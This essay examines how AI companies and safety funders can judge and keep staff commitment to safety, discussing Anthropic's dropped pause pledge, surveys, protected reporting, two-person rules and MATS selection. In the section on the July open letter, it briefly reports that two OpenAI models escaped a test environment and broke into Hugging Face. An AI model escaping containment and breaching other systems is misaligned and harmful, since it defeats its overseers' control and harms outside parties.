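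Critics objected most to how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy. Oliver Habryka, the head of LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post there that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses facing the Sirens. Another commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the financial conflicts of interest. Amodei was about to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, as was Karnofsky through his marriage to the company's president.

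A conflict of interest is a reason to examine an argument more carefully, but the argument may still be right. Williams and Freund don't work for Anthropic, and their first reaction to the revision was negative. After studying it, they largely accepted Anthropic's reasons and thought it better to drop a pledge openly than to keep one the company wouldn't follow. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they faulted the company for letting people believe the pledge was binding.

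### Learning or rationalising

Someone who learns from experience and someone who rationalises can explain a change of mind in the same way, so what they wrote beforehand is better evidence. Karnofsky's record is fairly good. While promoting such policies in 2023, he supported clauses that would release a company from its commitments if others raced ahead, and said he hoped the policies would lead to regulation. Even Habryka found what Karnofsky had told him consistent over time. Karnofsky's views may therefore have changed less than the company's position did.

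In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which the company would pause were "very clear", and called such criticism lazy. He has since said that he meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, and that Anthropic could still change them. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that he and others had made the company's commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement.

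Critics should face the same test. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article replied that they would gladly give him credit if they could see where he had said so in advance.

The direction in which someone changes their mind is also evidence of whether they are learning or rationalising. Suppose a person who is learning revises their position in the convenient direction half the time, and a rationaliser does so 90% of the time. If observers start out thinking the two equally likely, three convenient revisions in a row should make them 85% confident that the person is a rationaliser. One inconvenient revision after that should lower their confidence to 54%.

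These figures depend heavily on how strict the person's original policy was. If it was far too strict, as Karnofsky says, an honest learner would mostly loosen it. If 80% of an honest learner's revisions were convenient, observers who saw the same three revisions would be only 59% confident that the person was rationalising. Much of the dispute over the policy is about whether it was too strict to begin with.

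On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced what looks like a costly decision to put off training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The same article reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei wrote that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

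Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is evidence against the view that the company will never slow down for safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up half its lead. But its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so the decision may not have cost the people who made it any money.

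Earlier predictions don't settle what the delay means. In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. Amodei says the company acted on its own initiative to meet a higher standard, so Karnofsky could still be right. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but he did not say how long "extended" was. If he had predicted that Anthropic would not delay a training run by more than 30 days before 2028, readers could tell whether he was wrong.

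Karnofsky says he has a private document describing when Anthropic should pause alone. He doubts he could turn it into a good public commitment, because too much depends on the politics of the time and on what evidence would persuade people. That is a fair objection to a binding rule, but the document could still be useful as evidence. If he gave a dated copy to someone outside the company, that person could later compare it with what Anthropic did. If he argued that circumstances had changed, he would have to say which ones.

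Anthropic's gradual changes are harder to judge. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried that removing fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows but no single moment sets off an alarm. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Frequent revisions may just mean the company is learning quickly, but a reader who compares each version only with the one before it could miss a large change, as the evaluator whose testing time kept shrinking did. Comparing each new version with the first would make such a change easier to see.

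### What a sincere candidate cannot know

Suppose a candidate tells an interviewer that she would support halting a dangerous model even if it made her shares worthless. She means it, and her referees confirm that she once gave up a good job on principle. Four years later, she is on a launch team with colleagues she admires when she reads an alarming test result, and she sincerely concludes that it is a false alarm. She may still be willing to give up her shares for safety, but she doesn't think this result calls for it.

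No interview could have detected this change, because it had not happened yet. An interviewer might learn something about how she reasons by asking when she last reached a conclusion that went against her own interests, or what weaknesses she sees in her own plan for making AI safe. Having friends and a reputation outside the company might also make it easier for her to disagree with colleagues. These signs are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether they predict how people judge risks after several years at an AI company.

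Before starting the job, the candidate could write down which test results would make her oppose a release and what would make her resign, and leave a copy with a friend who works elsewhere. The note would record what she thought before she had a salary, a team and a reputation at the company to protect. It couldn't force her to act on it, and she might later have good reasons to disagree with it.

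## How to check commitment after hiring, and when to rely on safeguards instead

An employer can observe people for years after hiring them. It can survey staff, follow up the concerns they raise, look at who gets promoted and record what the organization gives up for safety. All of this evidence is hard to interpret, mostly because people choose what to report and when to leave.

### Surveys that follow the same people

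A confidential survey, repeated every six months, can show whether staff still feel able to object. Questions about recent events work better than questions about values, because "Did you see a safety problem that you didn't report, and why not?" is harder to answer with a slogan than "Do you put safety first?" But research on integrity tests suggests that someone who hides a lapse from colleagues will probably hide it in a survey too. In a team of six, a manager may also guess who gave which answer.

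A list experiment, the method that exposed inflated answers in Korea, makes it harder to tell how any one person answered. The company randomly splits its staff in half. One half sees four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other half sees the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a safety problem to protect my career or my shares." If the first half averages 2.10 true statements and the second averages 2.25, about 15% of staff have kept quiet. With a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way for 2,000 respondents and about 28 for 200, so the method is useful only to large employers.

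Rapid growth makes company-wide survey averages misleading, because a drop may come mostly from newcomers' answers. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023, according to Palazzolo, and now has more than 5,000. To see whether individuals have changed, the company has to link each person's answers over time, which makes the survey less anonymous. An outside firm could keep the names and give the company only totals.

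### Concerns, promotions and sacrifices

A high count of safety concerns raised by staff can be good news, because it may mean that staff report more of the problems they find. Suppose one team meets 30 safety problems in a year and reports 10, while another meets 15 and reports 12. The second team looks more dangerous if we count only reports, although it had half as many problems. Underreporting is also common in ordinary workplaces. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2016) cites an official audit which suggested that American employees leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a reward.

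A company can get around this by planting some problems, much as employers send their staff fake phishing emails. It could put a doctored result in each of ten evaluations and count how many of the ten reach the person who decides on the release. Staff who know about the tests may mistake a real problem for a test, though. The company should also track what happens to each genuine concern, including how long the reply took, whether anything changed and whether the person who raised it thought the answer was adequate.

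Staff learn what a company values by watching whom it promotes. The company could list everyone who formally opposed a launch and check how many were promoted within two years. Suppose 12 people objected, four of them left, and three of the other eight were promoted. The promotion rate is 38% among the objectors who stayed, compared with 30% for everyone who started in similar posts, but it falls to 25% when the four who left are included. Twelve people are too few to prove much either way, and managers may reward people who object politely to things that don't matter. The company may learn more by checking what happened to the person who delayed its most profitable launch.

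Decisions that cost money are better evidence than statements, but companies publicise their sacrifices and say little about launches that went ahead over objections. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when it refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That was a real penalty, even if the publicity brought in customers. But to judge how often a company puts safety first, an outsider would need a list of every release to which someone objected. Three costly delays are much stronger evidence if staff objected four times than if they objected 40 times.

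The list should also include an estimate of each delay's cost, written before the decision. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its six-week training delay in November, but its executives may have expected them to fall. A written estimate would show what they thought they were giving up.

### What leavers say

People who are leaving can speak more freely than those who stay, but they may still own shares or need a reference. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) warns that he was a junior employee, wrote down very little at the time, and describes emotionally intense moments partly because doing so doesn't break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Readers therefore learn more about his conversations with colleagues than about the company's technical work.

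People who leave can also choose to be vague about why. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February, he quoted poets in his farewell post. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* called the post "cryptic", and commentators had to guess whether a compromise on safety had prompted him to leave.

Exit interviews would be more useful if someone outside the company conducted them and asked everyone the same questions. The interviewer could repeat the questions a year later, when many leavers will have sold their shares and settled into another job. By then some will have forgotten details or adopted their new colleagues' opinions, so the company needs both sets of answers.

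### When the most committed leave first

Suppose all ten members of a team conclude that their company has become reckless. The least committed would give up at most $1 million to leave, the next at most $2 million, and so on up to $10 million, for an average of $5.5 million. Each person resigns if leaving would cost less than their limit.

| Cost of resigning, in unvested shares | Number who resign | Average limit of those who stay |
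|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 8 | $1.5 million |
| $7.5 million | 3 | $4.0 million |
| $12 million | 0 | $5.5 million |

Nobody's commitment changes in any of these cases. When leaving costs $7.5 million, the three most committed people go, and the rest look less committed than the original team. When leaving costs $12 million, nobody goes, and the company could present this as loyalty even though all ten think it is reckless. A rise in the share price would be enough to move the team from the $7.5 million case to the $12 million case.

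If average commitment at a company falls from $5.5 million to $4 million, the three most committed of its ten members may have left, or all ten may have lost about a quarter of their commitment. The company can find out which by checking the seven members who were least committed at the start. Their average will still be $4 million if departures explain the fall, but about $2.9 million if everyone became less committed.

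Departures can also make a workforce look better. If a richer rival hires the three least committed people, the average among the other seven is $7 million. The study of law enforcement officers found a similar pattern, with officers who had stronger public service motivation less likely to resign. An AI company could check whether its more or less committed people are leaving by comparing leavers' last survey answers with those of the people who stayed.

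### What it cost to sign the July letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now.

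Most people risked very little by signing. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so an engineer at either company who signed was publicly agreeing with their employer.

Some signatories withheld their names, evidently because they expected signing openly to harm them. An unofficial copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24%) are anonymous. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter that criticised confidentiality agreements and asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism. Six of them (46%) stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The 2024 group is tiny, but people may well find criticising an employer riskier than petitioning a government.

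The list doesn't rank the companies by commitment either. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, and employees have more reason to sign if their chief executive has signed.

The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree. One OpenAI employee opposes stopping AI development, while another, Leo Gao, thinks the companies must coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive. Mowshowitz thinks the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views could sign, and he approves. The ambiguity makes the letter more useful politically, but signing it is weaker evidence of character. Amodei signed it, and so did Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Amodei's company in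 protest six weeks later.

Signing a letter about military uses of AI, as nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees did, was probably harder. They urged their employers to resist pressure to loosen limits on military use, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused. The signers were therefore opposing business their own managers may have wanted, although each had the protection of a long list of names.

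### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon left Anthropic in September, writing that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had worked there for four months. Employees' shares begin to vest after six, and he told Axios that he had left before any of his vested. If, hypothetically, he had been due $4 million in shares over four years, with an eighth vesting at six months, he could have collected $500,000 by staying two more months. Axios contrasted him with researchers at other companies who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

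His decision is good evidence of his commitment, though it also brought him some status as a critic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so attacking both companies may have put some of his own money at risk.

The resignation is weaker evidence about Anthropic. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which, seven months earlier, it had dropped the commitment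 to pause.

Two senior colleagues agreed with parts of Coxon's warning and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). They may have annoyed some managers just before a stock-market listing, but they gave up no shares, and Anthropic later warned investors of existential risk in its prospectus.

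Staying doesn't show that Hubinger and Marks are less committed than Coxon, since they may believe they can do more good inside the company. Marks's remark about senior staff is also ambiguous. Anthropic may promote people who worry about safety, or senior people may know more about the dangers. Many of them also joined when most recruits came from the AI safety community. The most senior employees tend to own the most shares, so their concern doesn't show how they would vote on a delay.

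### What staff told reporters in November

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Her article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

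These people risked their jobs if their employers identified them, a larger risk than signing a letter the chief executive has signed. But none of them faced public consequences, and the companies employ about 16,000 people between them, so two dozen sources can't show how common the view is. A list experiment run by an outsider could estimate that. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us".

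In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Her sources were three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Rapid hiring alone could explain this by diluting the culture. People who left because they disliked the new culture are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who left for other reasons. Anthropic responded that it remains true to its vision and wants AI companies to compete on safety.

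Nolan also found that prominent safety researchers outside Anthropic had openly broken with it before the listing. Employees who cared about outside researchers' opinions had a reason to stay when those researchers admired Anthropic, but now they have a reason to leave. The company might lose them even if it treats safety the same way as before, and Shaya Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues gives others an argument for leaving too.

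### Character compared with circumstances

Researchers who study workplace accidents have long compared the effects of people's character with those of their surroundings. They call the main feature of the surroundings safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of whether their organisation really enforces its safety policies. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist, Wallace and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis of many earlier studies, found that safety knowledge and the motivation to work safely had the strongest relationships with safe behaviour, with safety climate close behind. The safety climate of the whole group had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. This may be partly because a serious accident often requires several people to let a problem pass.

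Personality is modestly related to accidents. One meta-analysis found correlations of 0.27 for low conscientiousness and 0.26 for low agreeableness, each of which accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. *A Meta-Analysis Of Personality And Workplace Safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) later compared personality with safety climate. Climate accounted for most of the explained variation in safety-related behaviour, but personality accounted for a substantial part that climate did not. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several meta-analyses and calls safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes.

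These findings suggest that an AI company would gain from improving the conditions people work in as well as choosing them carefully. But the findings are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Careful people may create a good climate, and an accident may persuade staff that their employer never took safety seriously. The experiment in which working auditors became more lenient after merely imagining that a company had hired them is better evidence that circumstances change behaviour.

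The comparison with AI companies is also loose. A builder can clip on a harness in a few seconds to protect her own life, whereas an evaluator who asks for a delay may lose money to protect strangers. Agreeable people behave more safely at work, perhaps because they follow the rules and look out for others, but an agreeable evaluator on a launch team might be the first to give in to pressure to launch.

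### How the US military rechecks people who handle nuclear weapons

The US military keeps checking the people who guard, maintain or could launch its nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the 1960s, begins with a background investigation, a review of medical records and an interview. After that, members must report their own problems, and supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must report anything that might make a person unreliable, such as heavy drinking, debt or reckless behaviour. A commander can suspend someone's access at once and remove them later if the concern proves serious.

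Herbert Abrams, a physician who studied the programme, reported in 1991 that it had removed about 2% to 5% of its members each year since the mid-1970s. At 3% a year, about one in seven members would be removed within five years, all of whom had passed the entry checks.

An AI company could do something similar for the hundred or so people who can approve a release, sign a safety report or copy a model. A reviewer from outside their chain of command could meet each of them once a year and ask about changes in their shareholdings, debts and duties. Each person would have written down, on joining, which test results would make them oppose a release. The reviewer could read that statement and ask whether they had seen any such results.

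But people under continuing assessment still respond to their circumstances. In 2014 the US Air Force found that 92 officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, nearly half of its missile launch crews, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Investigators blamed much of the problem on pressure from commanders, who treated perfect scores as necessary for promotion, so removing the officers who cheated would have left that pressure in place.

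The programme also screens for the wrong trait for an AI company. It is meant to find people who will follow procedures and carry out valid orders, but a safety evaluator may need to defy a manager. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later forced him out. A company that rechecked its staff for "alignment with the mission" could easily remove people who question orders as Hering did.

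Frequent checks can also damage trust. Amodei has said he can be "entirely unfiltered" with employees because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts (Fortune, 2026). If staff expected a yearly inspection of their motives, they would probably become more guarded, and those with doubts about the company would have the most reason to hide them. This is a reason to limit the checks to a few powerful posts and to ask about conduct and money rather than beliefs.

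### Safeguards for people with ordinary motives

The nuclear forces also follow a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon. The rule is useful even if neither person is exceptional. In the first section's example, each of 50 employees could hide a dangerous test result alone. Suppose they now work in 25 pairs, and a pair can hide a result only if both members agree.

| Reliability of each person | Chance that nobody hides a result, working alone | Chance that nobody hides a result, working in pairs |
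|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 78% |

Pairs of people who are 90% reliable do better than individuals who are 99% reliable. This assumes that the members of a pair decide independently, but friends who hold the same shares and have the same manager may not. If a 99% reliable person goes along with a dishonest partner half the time, the chance that no pair hides a result falls from 99.8% to 78%. A company could make decisions more independent by pairing people from different departments, or an employee with an outsider.

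An outside evaluator whose reputation depends on finding faults has a career reason to look hard for them, as long as the company can't replace her with someone more lenient or stop her from publishing. Her fee should come from a regulator or from a fund that every AI company contributes to, so that no single company is her client.

Protected reporting makes it less risky for an employee to pass on a warning. California's law on frontier AI, as passed in 2025, forbids companies to retaliate against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to the person who used it. An employee who would never give up $2 million for safety might still file a report if it didn't cost them any money. Colleagues may still avoid the person afterwards, and people outside the covered safety roles may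 have weaker legal protection.

Rules fixed in advance help because people write them before they know which launch the rules will delay. If a certain test result delays any release by 30 days, the manager who enforces the rule doesn't need to be brave, and anyone who wants an exception has to argue for it openly. The people who measure the danger should have nothing to lose from the result, so that they avoid the pressure Holden Karnofsky felt under Anthropic's old policy. For the same reason, it is better to give the final decision on a release to people who own no shares.

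Experts told Nolan in July that no single company could credibly slow down alone, though companies do sometimes stop briefly. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a long delay would be much easier for each company if a law bound them all. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the recent incidents "a warning shot".

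### Who writes and enforces the rules

One objection is that safeguards only move the problem, because people still have to write the rules, inspect the companies and impose the penalties. An inspector may hope for a job at the company she inspects, which could pay her ten times as much. Legislators may want the industry's donations. A board can rewrite a policy it finds inconvenient, and Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than three years.

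Safeguards can require less commitment than they replace, even though people have to enforce them. An inspector with a secure salary and no shares gives up very little by reporting a fault, so she needs far less commitment than an engineer who would lose millions by reporting it. A two-year ban on inspectors joining companies they have inspected would remove some of the temptation to overlook faults. There are also fewer inspectors than engineers, so a regulator can spend longer choosing and checking each one. Several bodies can also watch the same company, so a dangerous release would have to get past all of them.

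Commitment still matters where no rule exists yet. If a model does something that no threshold covers, an employee has to decide whether to report it. Outside reviewers can examine only the results they receive, so they also depend on people inside the company. A company can reduce this dependence by automatically sending reviewers every test result, so that an employee would have to deliberately hide one to keep it from them.

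## How safety funders select grantees and fellows

A funder usually sees applicants for a few hours, supports them for a few months and then has no say over what they do, whereas an AI company can watch the people it hires and change their duties. MATS, a non-profit fellowship with about 446 alumni, is the largest training programme in AI safety research, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. MATS told applicants for its autumn 2026 fellowship that applying would take one to two hours.

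MATS fellows spend 12 weeks working with an experienced researcher, who may be an employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In summer 2026, each fellow received a $15,000 stipend plus housing and meals. The stipend equals $65,000 a year, and a staff software engineer at Anthropic earns five or six times that before any equity. Fellows' commitment will therefore be tested most after they leave the program.

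### How MATS chooses fellows

MATS says it wants people who are "genuinely committed" to making AI safe and who aren't just looking for a career in AI. It accepts about 4% to 7% of applicants. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship. MATS used language models to reject those who clearly fell short and to help grade the rest. In the track for experimental research, half of the score was for research skills, 35% for technical ability, 15% for soft skills such as communication, and none for motivation. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, and about 120 people received offers.

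*B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* analyses some evidence about motivation that MATS collected from applicants. Applicants put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely their order matched its own. They also listed their previous involvement in AI safety and said how long it had lasted. In a random pair of one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher risk-ordering score about 65% of the time. For the number of kinds of past involvement, the figure was only 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

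Mentors ranked 15% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth on the risk-ordering question and 4% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. MATS calls the question an effective screen that takes little effort to use. It probably identifies people who know the field, but an ambitious applicant can learn the expected order in an afternoon, and a committed one may disagree with it. Another limitation is that the analysis tested whether the answers predicted mentors' choices, which may have depended mostly on skill.

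MATS has better evidence on earlier fellows, because mentors rated them after working with them. The ratings covered expertise, research, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared the average rating with fellows' applications and reviewers' scores. In three groups of 55 to 67 fellows, the applications and scores together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. For two of the groups, the reviewers' scores included one for motivation.

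The mentors may not have judged motivation separately. MATS (2026) found that a single general impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation across the four ratings. A mentor who admired a fellow's experiments probably also rated that fellow as more committed. A mentor should learn more about a fellow's commitment from twelve weeks of working together than from an interview, but only if the mentor looks for something other than good research.

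The analysis suggests replacing the list of past involvement with a question about what applicants have built, published or contributed. That would distinguish a person who spent a year on a project from one who attended three short courses, but it wouldn't show whether the year was a sacrifice. In a 2024 MATS survey, 30% of the alumni who responded said they would have taken part without a stipend. That may reflect ambition as much as commitment, as with other low-paid routes into a well-paid field. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor.

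### How grantmakers choose

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017, worth just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. *Closing the LTFF*, which announced the fund's closure in August 2026, explained that the fund had relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. Such grantmakers can recognise a good research plan, and they may know the applicant or someone who has worked with them. They are also likely to favour people who think as they do.

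EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which plans to decide quickly on grants, typically below $150,000. Its announcement stresses new projects and tolerance of failure, and doesn't mention any check on applicants' motives. This is understandable for a fund that wants to pay for a three-month pilot, because useful work stays useful even if the person who did it later joins a frontier company.

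Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder in the field. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that many of its staff are involved in the communities it funds or have close personal ties to them, and describes these ties as a source of both useful information and conflicts. A grantmaker who has known an applicant for years may remember which jobs they turned down, but may not know that an applicant they have never met made the same choices.

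### What became of MATS alumni

MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. These figures depend on who is counted and on what counts as safety work.

Seventy-two people answered the 2024 survey, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. The share of all alumni working on safety would be 36% if none of those who didn't answer worked on it, and 90% if all of them did. The real figure is probably well inside that range, though people who have left the field have less reason to answer.

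Only one respondent (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", meaning work to make AI more powerful. MATS also named two alumni who chose that answer too late to be counted. Of the three, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described their work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Alumni chose their own categories, so people with similar jobs could have chosen different ones.

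It is unclear how many MATS alumni work at frontier laboratories. MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and published a breakdown by cohort, but for one group of 18 people it lists 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier laboratories. The categories must overlap or contain errors, so they can't be read as separate destinations. MATS also warns that most respondents were engaged and successful alumni.

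A clearer count would record each person's employer, team and the purpose of their work. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni say they work on safety, and 30 of those 80 are at frontier companies. If ten of the 30 mostly make models follow instructions more reliably, which helps safety but also helps sell the product, then 80% of alumni work on safety under a broad definition and 70% under a strict one. Both figures are valid, but a funder that wants to know whether its money speeds up AI needs both.

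Staying out of frontier companies doesn't prove commitment either. Most participants in one MATS extension programme in 2024 wanted to join a frontier laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. Some alumni who work elsewhere may not have had an offer from a frontier laboratory.

### Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, announced Mechanize, a company that many of Epoch AI's supporters found alarming. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* reports that Mechanize aimed for "the full automation of all work". It planned to sell simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI developers could use to teach models to do people's jobs.

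The founders thought full automation would be good for the world as well as profitable. Besiroglu argued that it could bring great abundance and much higher living standards, and he estimated the market by adding up everything that workers earn. *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles* reports that he told the New York Times he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". The founders expected full automation to take 10 to 30 years.

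The announcement drew heavy criticism online (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*). Some effective altruists compared Mechanize to Anthropic, another company whose founders had ties to their movement and which might speed up AI. Epoch AI had by then received about $13 million from Coefficient Giving, so critics could reasonably feel that money meant to make AI safer had helped build the founders' expertise and reputation.

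The founders may never have been committed to safety. Epoch AI says in *Our funding* that its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that the organisation is neutral. Barnett had published an essay in 2023 warning that an indefinite pause in AI development could do great harm. A funder that asked about his views or read his writing would have learned that he might want AI to advance faster.

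A test of character would probably have missed this, since it doesn't show which beliefs a person will act on. Asking about beliefs would have worked better, but a funder that rejected people for these beliefs would have been screening for agreement and might have lost useful research. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI another $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched and $22.7 million in October 2026, so it presumably still thought the work was worth funding.

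Predicting whether a grantee will start a company that the funder regrets is much harder than learning the grantee's views, because few grantees ever start one. Suppose that five of 500 grantees will, and that a screen flags four of the five but also 10% of the others. It would flag about 54 people, only 7% of whom would start such a company, so the funder would have to turn away about 50 other grantees to stop those four.

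The type of work people do may predict whether they will move to commercial AI work better than their personal qualities do. Epoch AI's staff learned to design tests of what AI can do, and similar skills are useful for designing the tasks that train it. A funder could expect frontier companies and start-ups to want people with those skills, and decide in advance whether the research is valuable enough to justify training them.

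### Small first grants and renewals

A funder can start with a small grant and decide on a larger one after seeing the work. Similarly, MATS's *Winter 2024* describes a funded extension of 6 to 12 months for fellows who show strong research potential, and about 80% of those who apply for it are accepted. By then MATS has seen three months of their work, which is much better evidence than an application form.

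Funders could also use renewal decisions to assess more than research ability. They might ask whether the fellow reported a result that undermined their own project, or helped another team when there was no credit to gain. But fellows know that good conduct will help them win the renewal, and they have not yet been offered $400,000 a year to do something else. This method therefore detects careless or unreliable people sooner than it detects those whose behavior will change when their rewards do.

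Short grants also strain committed people. One MATS graduate said in the 2024 survey that working on short-term grants was too stressful. Someone without savings may take a more secure job before a renewal decision arrives. Funders could make this less likely by telling grantees the decision several months before their money runs out.

### Funding organisations instead of individuals

An organisation can supervise people in ways a distant funder cannot, since its managers see whether staff hide bad results. Its work can also continue when someone leaves, as Epoch AI's did after the founders of Mechanize left. Grants to individuals can be legally complicated for a charity, which is one reason the Long-Term Future Fund gave for closing.

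EA Funds argues that AI safety now has a greater shortage of organisations than of training programmes. New organisations would create jobs for people who might otherwise drift into frontier companies, as many idealistic law students did into large firms. However, a funder that supports only established groups will miss people without connections, including some who can see what is wrong with those groups. An organisation can also change direction and take all its staff with it.

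### Paying enough to keep people independent

METR, which tests frontier models, advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, explained that METR needs people who might otherwise work at those companies, and that the companies' rapidly rising pay had made recruiting harder. METR can't offer shares because it is a non-profit, so a researcher who chooses it over Anthropic may still give up a lot of money, but earns enough to pay a mortgage comfortably.

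Raising the pay of 20 researchers from $120,000 to $300,000 costs an extra $3.6 million a year, enough to employ 30 more at the lower salary. METR can afford to pay this much because donors committed about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates* in August 2026. Smaller groups may have to choose between keeping a few excellent people and training many who later leave.

### Conditions on later jobs

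A funder would struggle to enforce a fellow's promise not to work for a frontier company for several years, because California, where most of the leading American companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a job. Requiring fellows to repay their grant if they join such a company would be little better. If a fellow had to repay $60,000 after accepting a salary of $400,000, the new employer could cover it with a bonus worth less than two months' pay. A much larger penalty would deter applicants without savings, and a court might not enforce it.

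The funder would also have to decide which jobs break the promise. A ban on working at any frontier company would stop fellows from joining teams there that test models for deception. If the funder banned only capabilities work, people would argue over jobs such as "Alignment and pretraining". Fellows can also change teams after they join a company, and their employer may not let them tell a former funder what they are doing.

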